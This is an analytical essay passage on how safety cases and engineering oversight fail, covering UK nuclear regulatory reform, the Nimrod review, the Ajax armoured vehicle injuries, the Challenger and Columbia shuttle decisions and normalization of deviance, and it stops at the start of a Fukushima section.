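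York researcher Tim Kelly described seven traps in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, a year before the Nimrod review. Several match Haddon-Cave's list, including documents that nobody opens again and those that pile up detail without making an argument. But Kelly also described the "apologetic safety case", in which developers know that something does not work as intended and write a justification instead of fixing it, because redesign would cost too much.

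Another of Kelly's traps is the "approximation to the truth". For example, a diagram states that the developers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log, which shows a more complicated situation. Kelly also warned of an imbalance of skills, where organisations find people who can write a safety case but often lack people who can challenge its assumptions. Shortening the document solves neither problem and may make the approximation worse.

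Sujan et al. (2016) considered whether healthcare should adopt safety cases and noted the same criticism, that poor ones encourage a "tick-box" approach. In England, health service standards have required both the supplier of a digital system and the hospital that installs it to write a clinical safety case. A hospital could copy the supplier's document and appear to comply without anyone examining how its own staff use the system.

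### The nuclear review of 2025

In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton how to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. His *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that safety cases had grown so long and technical that people could not "see the wood for the trees", a phrase Haddon-Cave also used. Repeated safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications often ran to tens of thousands of pages. Companies and some regulators hired consultants to cope with the volume, which sustained firms that profit from complexity.

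Fingleton explained the growth mainly by incentives. A company that disagrees with a regulator can argue its position or do the extra work, and it often expects the argument to cost more. For example, if an unnecessary study would cost £200,000 and a month's delay from a dispute would cost £1 million (invented figures), the company will pay for the study. The next company may then treat the study as established good practice, so the expected standard rises even though the risk has not increased. Safety researchers call safety work that builds up without making operations safer "safety clutter".

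One of his examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established foreign design that Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation challenged its fuel-handling arrangements by citing a 30 cm lifting limit at Sizewell B, a plant of a different design. One of the alternatives discussed needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake controls on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

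These examples show that excessive caution costs money. They are weaker evidence that long safety cases make nuclear plants dangerous, because Fingleton also found that the industry had an excellent safety record. Haddon-Cave complained that paperwork had concealed a danger. Fingleton thought complexity might also conceal dangers, but most of his examples concern cost and delay.

He recommended shorter safety cases that operators would write for their own use. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed that safety cases were "excessively detailed" and promised concise ones that operators own and understand. They aimed to carry out all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

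By September 2026 ONR had published revised guidance on writing clearer and more proportionate safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It had also consulted on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Progress elsewhere was slower. The Centre for British Progress found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway, as reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). Companies still have to write better safety cases under the new guidance, and inspectors have to accept them.

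One part of the plan conflicts with what Haddon-Cave and Cullen learned about audits. Fingleton found that reviewers in the defence nuclear programme were repeating each other's technical work, so he wants the first group of reviewers to do most of the technical checking. A second group would check the process and examine selected high-risk areas, and a third would check that the management arrangements work. The regulator would stay outside this structure.

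This would remove duplication, but it relies heavily on the first group. The second group also needs to know which areas are high-risk. On the Nimrod, a reviewer who selected hazards by risk class could have skipped the fatal one, because the project team had misclassified it. Some checks would have to be random, or start from the aircraft or plant itself, to catch such a mistake.

### The charge of deregulation

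In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex call the reform a "deregulation drive" that rests on assumption. They object that Fingleton called the current treatment of nuclear risk excessive without giving readers evidence they could easily check. He did leave the consultation responses and the evidence behind his case studies unreferenced, partly so that people would speak openly, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the inspectors in his examples had better reasons than he reports. Stirling and Johnstone also argue that nuclear power is slower and more expensive than the alternatives, but this has little bearing on how long a safety case should be.

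The government's answer is "This is not deregulation", and Fingleton denied any intent to weaken nuclear safety. This is believable for the shorter safety cases, because deleting a duplicated analysis doesn't change the plant. But Fingleton also proposed changing the tests that determine how much safety the law requires.

He wanted to replace the "gross disproportion" test with a judgement of what is proportionate. Under his test, the gas heater firm would have a much better argument for leaving off the £400,000 guard. He noted that the courts have been inconsistent and that a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The government instead chose to define the term in legislation and promised to consult so that the level of protection stays the same.

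The dispute over radiation targets is similar. ONR has a benchmark for the yearly dose that a nuclear site gives to a member of the public in normal operation, below which its inspectors stop pressing for improvements. It comes from two assumptions: that a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is broadly acceptable, and that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to the risk of a fatal cancer, in proportion even at very low doses. This gives

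0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

Fingleton called this overly conservative, since the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert. Defenders of the benchmark say it only guides inspectors, but Fingleton replied that companies and regulators treat it as a target.

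The UK government agrees that the benchmark is too low but is keeping the assumption about low doses. If it also keeps the one-in-a-million figure, the same calculation will give the same benchmark. Raising the benchmark would then mean accepting a larger estimated risk before inspectors stop pressing. That may be sensible, given the benefits of nuclear power, but it is a decision about safety as well as paperwork, and the critics are right to ask for evidence. The government asked an expert panel to define the terms by June 2026. According to Wangmo, some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

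ONR's findings are a reason for caution about cutting too much. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that ONR's chief inspector judged the industry safe in October 2026 but also called for improvements to the periodic safety review at Sizewell B.

### Which details are worth keeping

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to slim them down, not abolish them. His own investigation used the hazard log and the fleet's maintenance records to expose the errors in the Nimrod's safety case. He would have had much less to test if he had been given only a two-page summary saying that the risks were under control. The false claims about the Nimrod were also brief. Saying that a compartment has a fire suppression system takes one sentence, which could have remained in a much shorter report.

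Hawkins separates useful detail from bloat by requiring everything in the main argument to have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. For the Nimrod, this would include the temperature of the duct, the condition of its insulation and the ways fuel could reach it. Evidence about staff qualifications or the quality of an analysis belongs in a separate argument, attached to the claim it supports. He also separates the claims about operation, so that crews and mechanics can find the ones they need to act on. He blames much of the bulk on authors who mix all this together and add material "just in case".

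A reviewer can also ask whether a decision would change if the detail were different. If the duct is hot throughout the flight and not only at engine start, the RAF has to insulate it better or stop using it, but a different reference number on a consultant's quality certificate would not change any decision.

Both tests depend on someone having understood the hazard. Before the accident, nobody had connected the RAF's earlier reports of fuel overflowing during refuelling with the hot duct, so an engineer applying either test might have dismissed those reports and left out the evidence that mattered most. Cullen's approach guards against this better than simple shortening does, because the main argument stays brief but cites the full records, where someone who suspects a different chain of causes can still look for it.

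## British defence after the Nimrod review, and the Ajax vehicle

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but write them differently. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", because people writing a safety case tend to start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Ministry staff would write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also set out six principles under the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

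If the Nimrod's safety case had been home-grown and accessible, the mechanics who knew how often fuel couplings leaked could have found the false leak rate and corrected it. "Succinct" and "document-lite" mean nearly the same thing.

### What the ministry adopted

The ministry kept safety cases but did not adopt the new name. It still used the old term in its 2023 contract standard and 2024 guidance.

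The Ministry of Defence only partly accepted the advice to write safety cases in-house. Under the 2023 standard the contractor still produces the safety case, as BAE Systems did for much of the Nimrod's. In aviation, however, a named officer called the duty holder now owns a safety case for the whole air system. The manufacturer supplies the design evidence, and the duty holder has to combine it with evidence about maintenance, training and actual use. This compromise is sensible because the manufacturer has the drawings and the squadron knows what crews do. A duty holder for the Nimrod would have been expected to notice that crews used the duct throughout the flight.

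The SHAPED principles are harder to enforce because competent people can disagree about whether a document is succinct, whereas an auditor can spot a missing signature. Fingleton found in 2025 that reviewers in the defence nuclear programme were repeating each other's technical work, so at least one part of defence was still far from document-lite.

### The Military Aviation Authority and the Defence Safety Authority

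Haddon-Cave also wanted a single, independent regulator. Several offices had shared responsibility for military airworthiness, and the ministry had weakened them by cutting posts and audits. The ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, just after retiring XV230's type of Nimrod. The authority writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft types, approves the organisations that design and maintain them, and audits units and contractors. It can withdraw an approval or stop an aircraft from flying.

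The main change was to put the regulator outside the chains of command that buy and fly aircraft, so its staff had no targets for savings or flying hours. But the regulator is still part of the ministry. The defence secretary is responsible for both the regulator and the people it regulates, and a serving officer on its staff may later be posted to a unit they have audited. The ministry needs a strong internal regulator partly because nobody can prosecute the ministry under the Health and Safety at Work Act, and HSE can only issue a formal censure.

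In 2015 the ministry placed the authority inside a new Defence Safety Authority, alongside an accident investigation branch and regulators for other areas, including land systems. The regulators for army vehicles and military aircraft now had the same independent head. The change also put another layer between the aviation regulator and the top of the ministry.

It is hard to tell whether these changes have made flying safer, because losses like XV230 are rare. Suppose the RAF used to lose an aircraft to a neglected hazard once every ten years on average (an invented figure). By the 3/*n* rule, the RAF would need about 30 years without such a loss, until 2040, to show that the rate had fallen. The RAF has also replaced many of its older aircraft since 2006, which should have reduced some risks anyway. A quicker test would be to compare the claims in a random sample of current safety cases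 with maintenance records.

### Ajax and the first injuries

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics makes for the British Army in south Wales. The Army had planned to deploy a brigade equipped with them by 2020 (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). The programme is now several years late.

The ministry received the first reports of problems in December 2018, according to the defence publisher Janes. Scientists at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) advised that nobody had independently assured the vehicle's safety, because the ministry was relying on calculations by General Dynamics. Unlike the independent adviser on the Nimrod, who had approved the manufacturer's reports without reading them, these scientists reported the gap, but trials continued.

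David King, who reviewed the health and safety concerns for the ministry, published his report in December 2021. By then 310 soldiers had been exposed to the noise and vibration. The noise exceeded the legal limit. The defence minister Jeremy Quin blamed the exposure on repeated failures to act on warnings from experts and crews. King found that the ministry considered safety less important than cost and time when it bought equipment. He wrote that the Army did not believe it might be harming people, especially through vibration, and tacitly assumed that soldiers "can and should endure such issues".

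The extent of the injuries is uncertain. UK Defence Journal carried a ministerial statement from December 2021 about 11 people with lasting hearing problems, seven of whom had hearing trouble before they worked on Ajax. Quin said the vehicle might have contributed to hearing loss in a small number of people, but that he could not yet establish a definite link. Nobody had been discharged because of vibration, although specialist assessments were still under way. Even if few people were injured, the failure to act was serious, because the ministry kept exposing people after its advisers had said it did not know the vehicle was safe.

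The lawyer Clive Sheldon then examined why these concerns had not reached the people who could act on them. He described a reluctance to raise problems and to hear about them, according to the *Ministerial statement on Ajax lessons learned review*. In 2023 the ministry accepted 15 of his 24 recommendations outright and the other nine in principle.

Sheldon found friction between Dstl and Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement organisation. Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reports that officials respected the scientists but often did not resolve their concerns. Dstl can now take such concerns to the ministry's chief scientific adviser, and the ministry has created a way to alert senior officials to safety issues. These changes give worried experts another way to reach senior officials, but they help much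 less if the programme's leaders are themselves too optimistic.

### The declaration of November 2025

In early November 2025 the ministry declared that Ajax had reached "initial operating capability", the point at which the Army can start using new equipment on operations. The day before, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, took the unusual step of asking five senior people about the safety risk. Felstead lists them as the official responsible for the programme, the commander of the field army, the head of the Army and his deputy, and the national armaments director. Pollard (2025) told Parliament later that month that they had reassured him in writing. UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reports that senior staff had told him the vehicle was "demonstrably safe".

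About a week after the declaration, soldiers took the vehicles to Salisbury Plain for Exercise Titan Storm. The Army halted the exercise after eight days, on 22 November, when about 30 soldiers reported symptoms like those of noise and vibration injury. The count later rose to 35, but two of those soldiers had symptoms unrelated to Ajax, according to Civil Service World's *'Angry is an understatement'*. Felstead's figure of 33 probably leaves those two out. In December, Pollard (2025) explained that he had paused the use of Ajax for training and exercises while investigators looked for the cause.

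In January 2026 he announced the results of a ministerial review of the advice he had received. Officials had not told him about the "full breadth of known" risks, particularly those from vibration, according to Forces News' *Furious defence minister sacks senior official responsible troubled Ajax programme*. The ministry removed Chris Bowbrick, the official responsible for the programme, and suspended the vehicle's operational status.

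The advice had also failed to add the risks together. Suppose that an exercise involves ten separate problems, each with a 2% chance of making a given soldier ill. Anyone who looks at them one at a time may find each of them tolerable. If they are independent, the chance that at least one affects the soldier is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

Among 200 soldiers, that means about 37 would be ill. These figures are invented. Real problems may make each other worse, which would raise the total.

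### Several causes, and exposure below the legal limits

According to Pollard (2026), the Army Safety Investigation Team identified no single cause and concluded that noise and vibration had been below the legal limits. It pointed to a mixture of incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, differences in training and experience, cold, and air quality inside the vehicle. Most of those affected had only temporary symptoms, and all had returned to normal duties by late April.

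The finding about legal limits seems to conflict with the symptoms, but the limits measure something narrower than whether a crew will feel well. For whole-body vibration, British law sets a daily limit of 1.15 metres per second squared, averaged over eight hours. The daily exposure is

*A*(8) = *a* × √(*T*/8),

where *a* is the vibration that reaches the person and *T* is the number of hours. At an invented level of 1.6, a soldier would reach the limit after about 4.1 hours. If a badly adjusted track raised the vibration by half, to 2.4, the limit would come after 1.8 hours. Staying within the law therefore depends on the condition of the vehicle and the length of the ride as well as on the design.

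The calculation also leaves out cold and bad air, and most of the slow swaying that causes motion sickness. A crew could stay under the limit and still become ill from a combination of these. The noise levels in 2021 were illegal, so measuring exposure again was reasonable, but a good result could not show that the vehicle was safe to use.

A separate panel of 51 experts reported in the summer. It agreed with the Army team that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it "within the correct parameters", according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). But the panel made 41 recommendations, on matters including maintenance, training, noise, vibration and motion sickness. UK Defence Journal reported that the ministry had accepted the priority recommendations in principle but was still settling the timetable.

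"Safe when properly maintained" can be a legitimate safety claim, since almost every machine needs maintenance, but whoever makes it has to show that users can maintain the machine properly. Tired soldiers in a cold field will sometimes get the track tension wrong. If a small error makes people ill, the designer should reduce the need for exact adjustment or make errors easy to notice. An automatic track tensioner would help more than another instruction in the manual, and the ministry now plans to fit one, subject to trials, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026).

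### The Simcock Review

Pollard commissioned a further independent review of the events before the declaration. Jonathan Simcock, who had led the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, published it on 30 November 2026. He concluded that in November 2025 the vehicle was "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". Its many design and build faults made it unreliable and hard to operate, maintain and train on. This goes further than the Army team's finding, because crews cannot correct design faults by following the manual.

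Simcock wrote that this was clear "with hindsight", but hindsight explains only part of the criticism. A premature declaration is easier to recognise after soldiers have fallen ill. However, the ministerial review had already established that officials knew of risks they left out of their advice, and Pollard had asked about safety before the declaration.

Fox and Lion reports that Simcock identified serious failures in quality, safety, assurance and listening. He blamed poor communication and optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. He found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept quiet about unfinished work. If Simcock is right, punishing dishonesty would not have been enough to prevent the false assurance about Ajax, since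 the people who gave it may have believed it.

Lynch (2026), in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, reports that soldiers had experienced the problems directly, but their superiors did not listen to them. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, accepted that "we did not listen well enough". The failure resembles the one at RAF Kinloss, where almost nobody knew the Nimrod's safety case existed.

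Simcock noted that Sheldon had already found many of the same shortcomings, although the programme's entire leadership had changed since then. He took this as evidence that the causes went beyond a few people's bad decisions to the culture and the system. The argument is persuasive, and it makes Bowbrick's removal look like a limited remedy. It also raises doubts about the ministry's response to Sheldon, whose recommendations it had accepted, in full or in principle, more than two years before the exercise.

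The ministry accepted Simcock's findings and began wider work on the conditions that had "weakened challenge" and "diluted concerns". It also added £2.2 billion to the budget, mainly for maintenance and support that it says it had always planned. The total is now over £8 billion for 589 vehicles. General Dynamics must report to Pollard's office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality. Limited training has resumed.

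### Aviation reforms and an army vehicle

The Military Aviation Authority does not regulate army vehicles, so it would be unfair to conclude from Titan Storm that the aviation reforms failed. Comparing Ajax with military aviation does not prove that the reforms worked either, because the regulator is only one of several differences. Aircrew and maintainers know that a neglected fault can bring an aircraft down, whereas the Army had long treated noise and discomfort as a normal part of service in armoured vehicles. Ajax was also a new design with production problems, while the Nimrod was an old aircraft with later additions.

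Ajax is a better test of whether the ministry spread the lessons beyond aviation, and the ministry's record there is poor. The Defence Safety Authority had existed for more than three years when the first reports arrived in 2018, yet the programme relied on the manufacturer's calculations and failed to act on users' reports. Haddon-Cave had criticised both weaknesses in 2009. Placing the land and aviation regulators in one organisation did not by itself change how the Army and its suppliers worked.

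Pollard reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when he promised to take "lessons from the aviation industry". Different named people in the Army will be responsible for operating Ajax and for maintaining it, so that a commander who wants to use a vehicle cannot overrule someone who thinks it is unfit. A maintenance officer with that authority might have stopped vehicles with missing bolts from joining the exercise.

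This would not have corrected the advice Pollard received before the declaration. All five people he asked were responsible for delivering the vehicle or for the force that would use it, and the regulator was not among them. A minister in the same position could also ask the Defence Safety Authority for its own written opinion and require the programme to attach any unresolved objections from Dstl and the crews. The authority would have to inspect vehicles and speak to soldiers before answering, because an opinion based on the programme's reports would probably be just as optimistic.

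## Challenger and Columbia: when engineers had to prove danger

NASA cleared each space shuttle flight on written assurances from the people who built and ran the vehicle, much as the British minister did with Ajax. Contractors certified that their parts were ready, and managers at three higher levels reviewed the certificates. Through these reviews, NASA approved the flights of Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Both times, worried engineers found they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

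### The booster seals

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup, and putty protected both from the heat. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, often called the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

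In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. An open joint could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign, but Thiokol did not think the test proved a serious problem. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so its managers waived the requirement. Many of them still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

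Gas had begun to damage the rings on the shuttle's second flight.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary ring lost 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) | Nobody reported it at the next top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded | Acceptable: erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot passed several primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
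| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup also eroded | A formal launch constraint, which the booster manager waived for the next six flights |

The erosion on 51-B was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, accepted an explanation that applied only to the nozzle joint. According to this explanation, the ring had never been able to seal, and putty had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak test. Mulloy relied on a higher test pressure to reveal such faults in future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him that if the analysis had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the others too.

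The leak test also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. When engineers doubled the nozzle test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle ring damage rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it showed whether the primary ring could seal.

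Senior officials heard little of this. An 18-page analysis in February 1985 identified cold as a factor, but the version that reached NASA headquarters was a single page that did not mention temperature. That December Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked for the erosion problem to be marked closed in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. He told the commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it".

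### Twenty-four flights and 1 in 100,000

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The exact equation behind the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%.

The record was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle every eight or nine flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record gave hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other. To support the managers' figure from experience alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without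 a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

NASA argued that the probability of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and said it relied on engineering judgment, not failure statistics. But its own engineers judged failure a thousand times more likely than its managers did. Feynman also cited a study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. He thought great care might bring the failure rate for a solid rocket below 1 in 100. After the Columbia accident, the shuttle had lost two crews in 113 flights, or about one in 57.

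Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through under its expected load. The design has already failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

### The teleconference before Challenger's launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst soot. Thiokol had also tested how well a compressed ring followed metal plates as they moved apart. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had still not regained contact after ten minutes at 50°F.

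The Presidential Commission reconstructed that evening's teleconference from testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a 75°F day. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal engineer, replied that far more had passed on the cold flight, but he had no data to quantify his concern.

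Thiokol then took a half-hour break. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the company could not do.

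Even a correct warning could not have proved that a given joint would fail, because five of the six joints of this type on Challenger held, as Feynman reminded Boisjoly at the hearings. Under the normal rule, the lack of data below 53°F was a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch once the engineers had to prove danger.

The normal rule cannot require complete proof of safety either, or no shuttle would ever fly. A workable rule is to stay within tested conditions unless someone has good evidence for going beyond them. Mulloy had some evidence from two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but the tests used a laboratory fixture rather than a real joint.

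The engineers also had a better argument in their own records. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was

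7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 0.3%.

This overstates the case somewhat, because the count leaves out the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather. The count was still a strong reason to wait for a warmer day. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

The two officials at the top of the launch decision chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, never heard about the argument. Mulloy thought it had been resolved at his level. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

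### Foam strikes on Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. Under the design requirements, the tank was not supposed to shed debris that could endanger the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. Engineers considered this dangerous in 1981, but as shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to see the damage as something to repair between missions.

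Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near one of the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The board found that this ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check. In October 2002 a piece from the ramp gouged the insulation on one of Atlantis's boosters. For the first time after a known loss from this ramp, managers declined to record the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", a label that would have required them to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. They asked for a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights.

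NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam loss from this area at 99%. Its calculation left out three earlier losses and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. Managers also heard that experienced workers had applied the foam, but that did not make it more likely to stay on. The second of the next two flights was Columbia's last. At the board's rate of 10% per flight, the chance of a loss on at least one of the two was 1 − 0.9², or 19%, compared with about 2% using the safety office's figure.

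NASA was under pressure to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that the pressure was excessive, but the workforce disagreed, and the board found the workforce's account more convincing.

### The debris model and the refused images

Foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, and engineers found the strike on film the next day. They estimated the damage with Crater, a model for small debris hitting the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of the pieces used to calibrate the model, and so about 400 times the energy at the same speed and density. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted this, partly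 because the model had exaggerated damage in the past, though only for much smaller debris. The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels, not tiles.

Engineers tried three times to get images of Columbia's wing in orbit, but shuttle managers declined to pursue them. The managers wanted to know whether the images were mandatory, and the engineers could not show that without knowing how bad the damage was. The board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe.

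NASA had handled a similar strike differently in 1988, when mission control told the crew of Atlantis to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile, and a thick aluminium plate under the gap may have saved the shuttle. Columbia was not carrying the arm in 2003, so outside images mattered more. The board described a rescue and repair effort that might have saved the crew, although some managers had assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing.

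Investigators later made a large hole in a mock-up of the wing by firing foam at it. After the test, a commentary in Today attacked the idea that people can assume a critical system is safe until they see signs of danger.

### Normalization of deviance

Both histories fit the idea of normalization of deviance, which also describes how fuel leaks stopped causing alarm on the Nimrod. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from NASA's records on the boosters, as she explained in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). When engineers found damage after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Compromises between safety, cost and schedule seemed normal to the engineers, and the summaries that reached senior managers left out most of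 the doubts.

This is different from breaking rules. Vaughan first assumed that NASA managers had knowingly broken them, then discovered that the actions she was studying followed procedure. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that allowed an exception after extra review. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan doubted that deterrence would prevent such decisions, because people who believe they are following the rules have little reason to fear punishment. However, the Presidential Commission found that this launch constraint did not go to a higher level of management, although NASA required it to.

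Accepting the O-ring damage also differed from reasonable learning by experience. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers treated these as failures, looked for the causes and tested repairs, so the falling rate was good evidence of improvement. The O-ring damage continued and nobody fully understood it, but managers became willing to accept more of it. One way to tell learning from growing tolerance is to decide in advance what result would stop the flights. Erosion of 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.090, should have been such a result.

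### Whether the theory excuses the managers

An obvious objection to Vaughan's account is that it excuses managers who overrode clear warnings. The Rogers Commission judged them much more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of life.

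Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, so Boisjoly's readers would not have taken the word as an alarm. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as bureaucratic routine. Vaughan also accuses the commission of misrepresenting a 1977 report in which the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. But the commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes Ray correctly, and it reproduces a 1979 memo he drafted that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

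Her better reply is that the engineers who opposed the launch had earlier helped prepare the analyses that justified flying. One of them, Boisjoly, testified that he had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. This is good evidence against the claim that managers spent years overruling engineers, but it is weaker for the final night, when the engineers had changed their minds and Thiokol's managers knew it. Normalization helps explain why the risk looked acceptable to Mulloy, but he could still have told Aldrich about the two-hour argument over whether the boosters would work.

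### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the approach, according to Michigan Public (2026). After months of deliberation, NASA and Boeing brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule about nine months after their launch.

In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page report on Boeing's Starliner astronaut flight and classified it as a "Type A mishap", the same category as Challenger and Columbia. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency should have used this classification from the start. He attributed the delay to internal pressure to keep Boeing on board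 and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

The late classification resembles the decision not to call the 2002 foam loss an anomaly, because schedule pressure favoured a milder label both times. For the return flight, though, doubts about the thrusters were enough to keep the astronauts off the capsule. Isaacman now wants Boeing and NASA to understand and fix the problems before anyone else flies in the capsule.

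## Fukushima Daiichi: the tsunami estimate that was set aside

In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The main reactor buildings stood on ground at about 10 metres. Nobody had recorded such a wave at the plant, whereas NASA's managers could examine scorched seals and photographs of falling foam. TEPCO asked for more study and built no defences against it. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site to about 15.5 metres. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

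### The design basis

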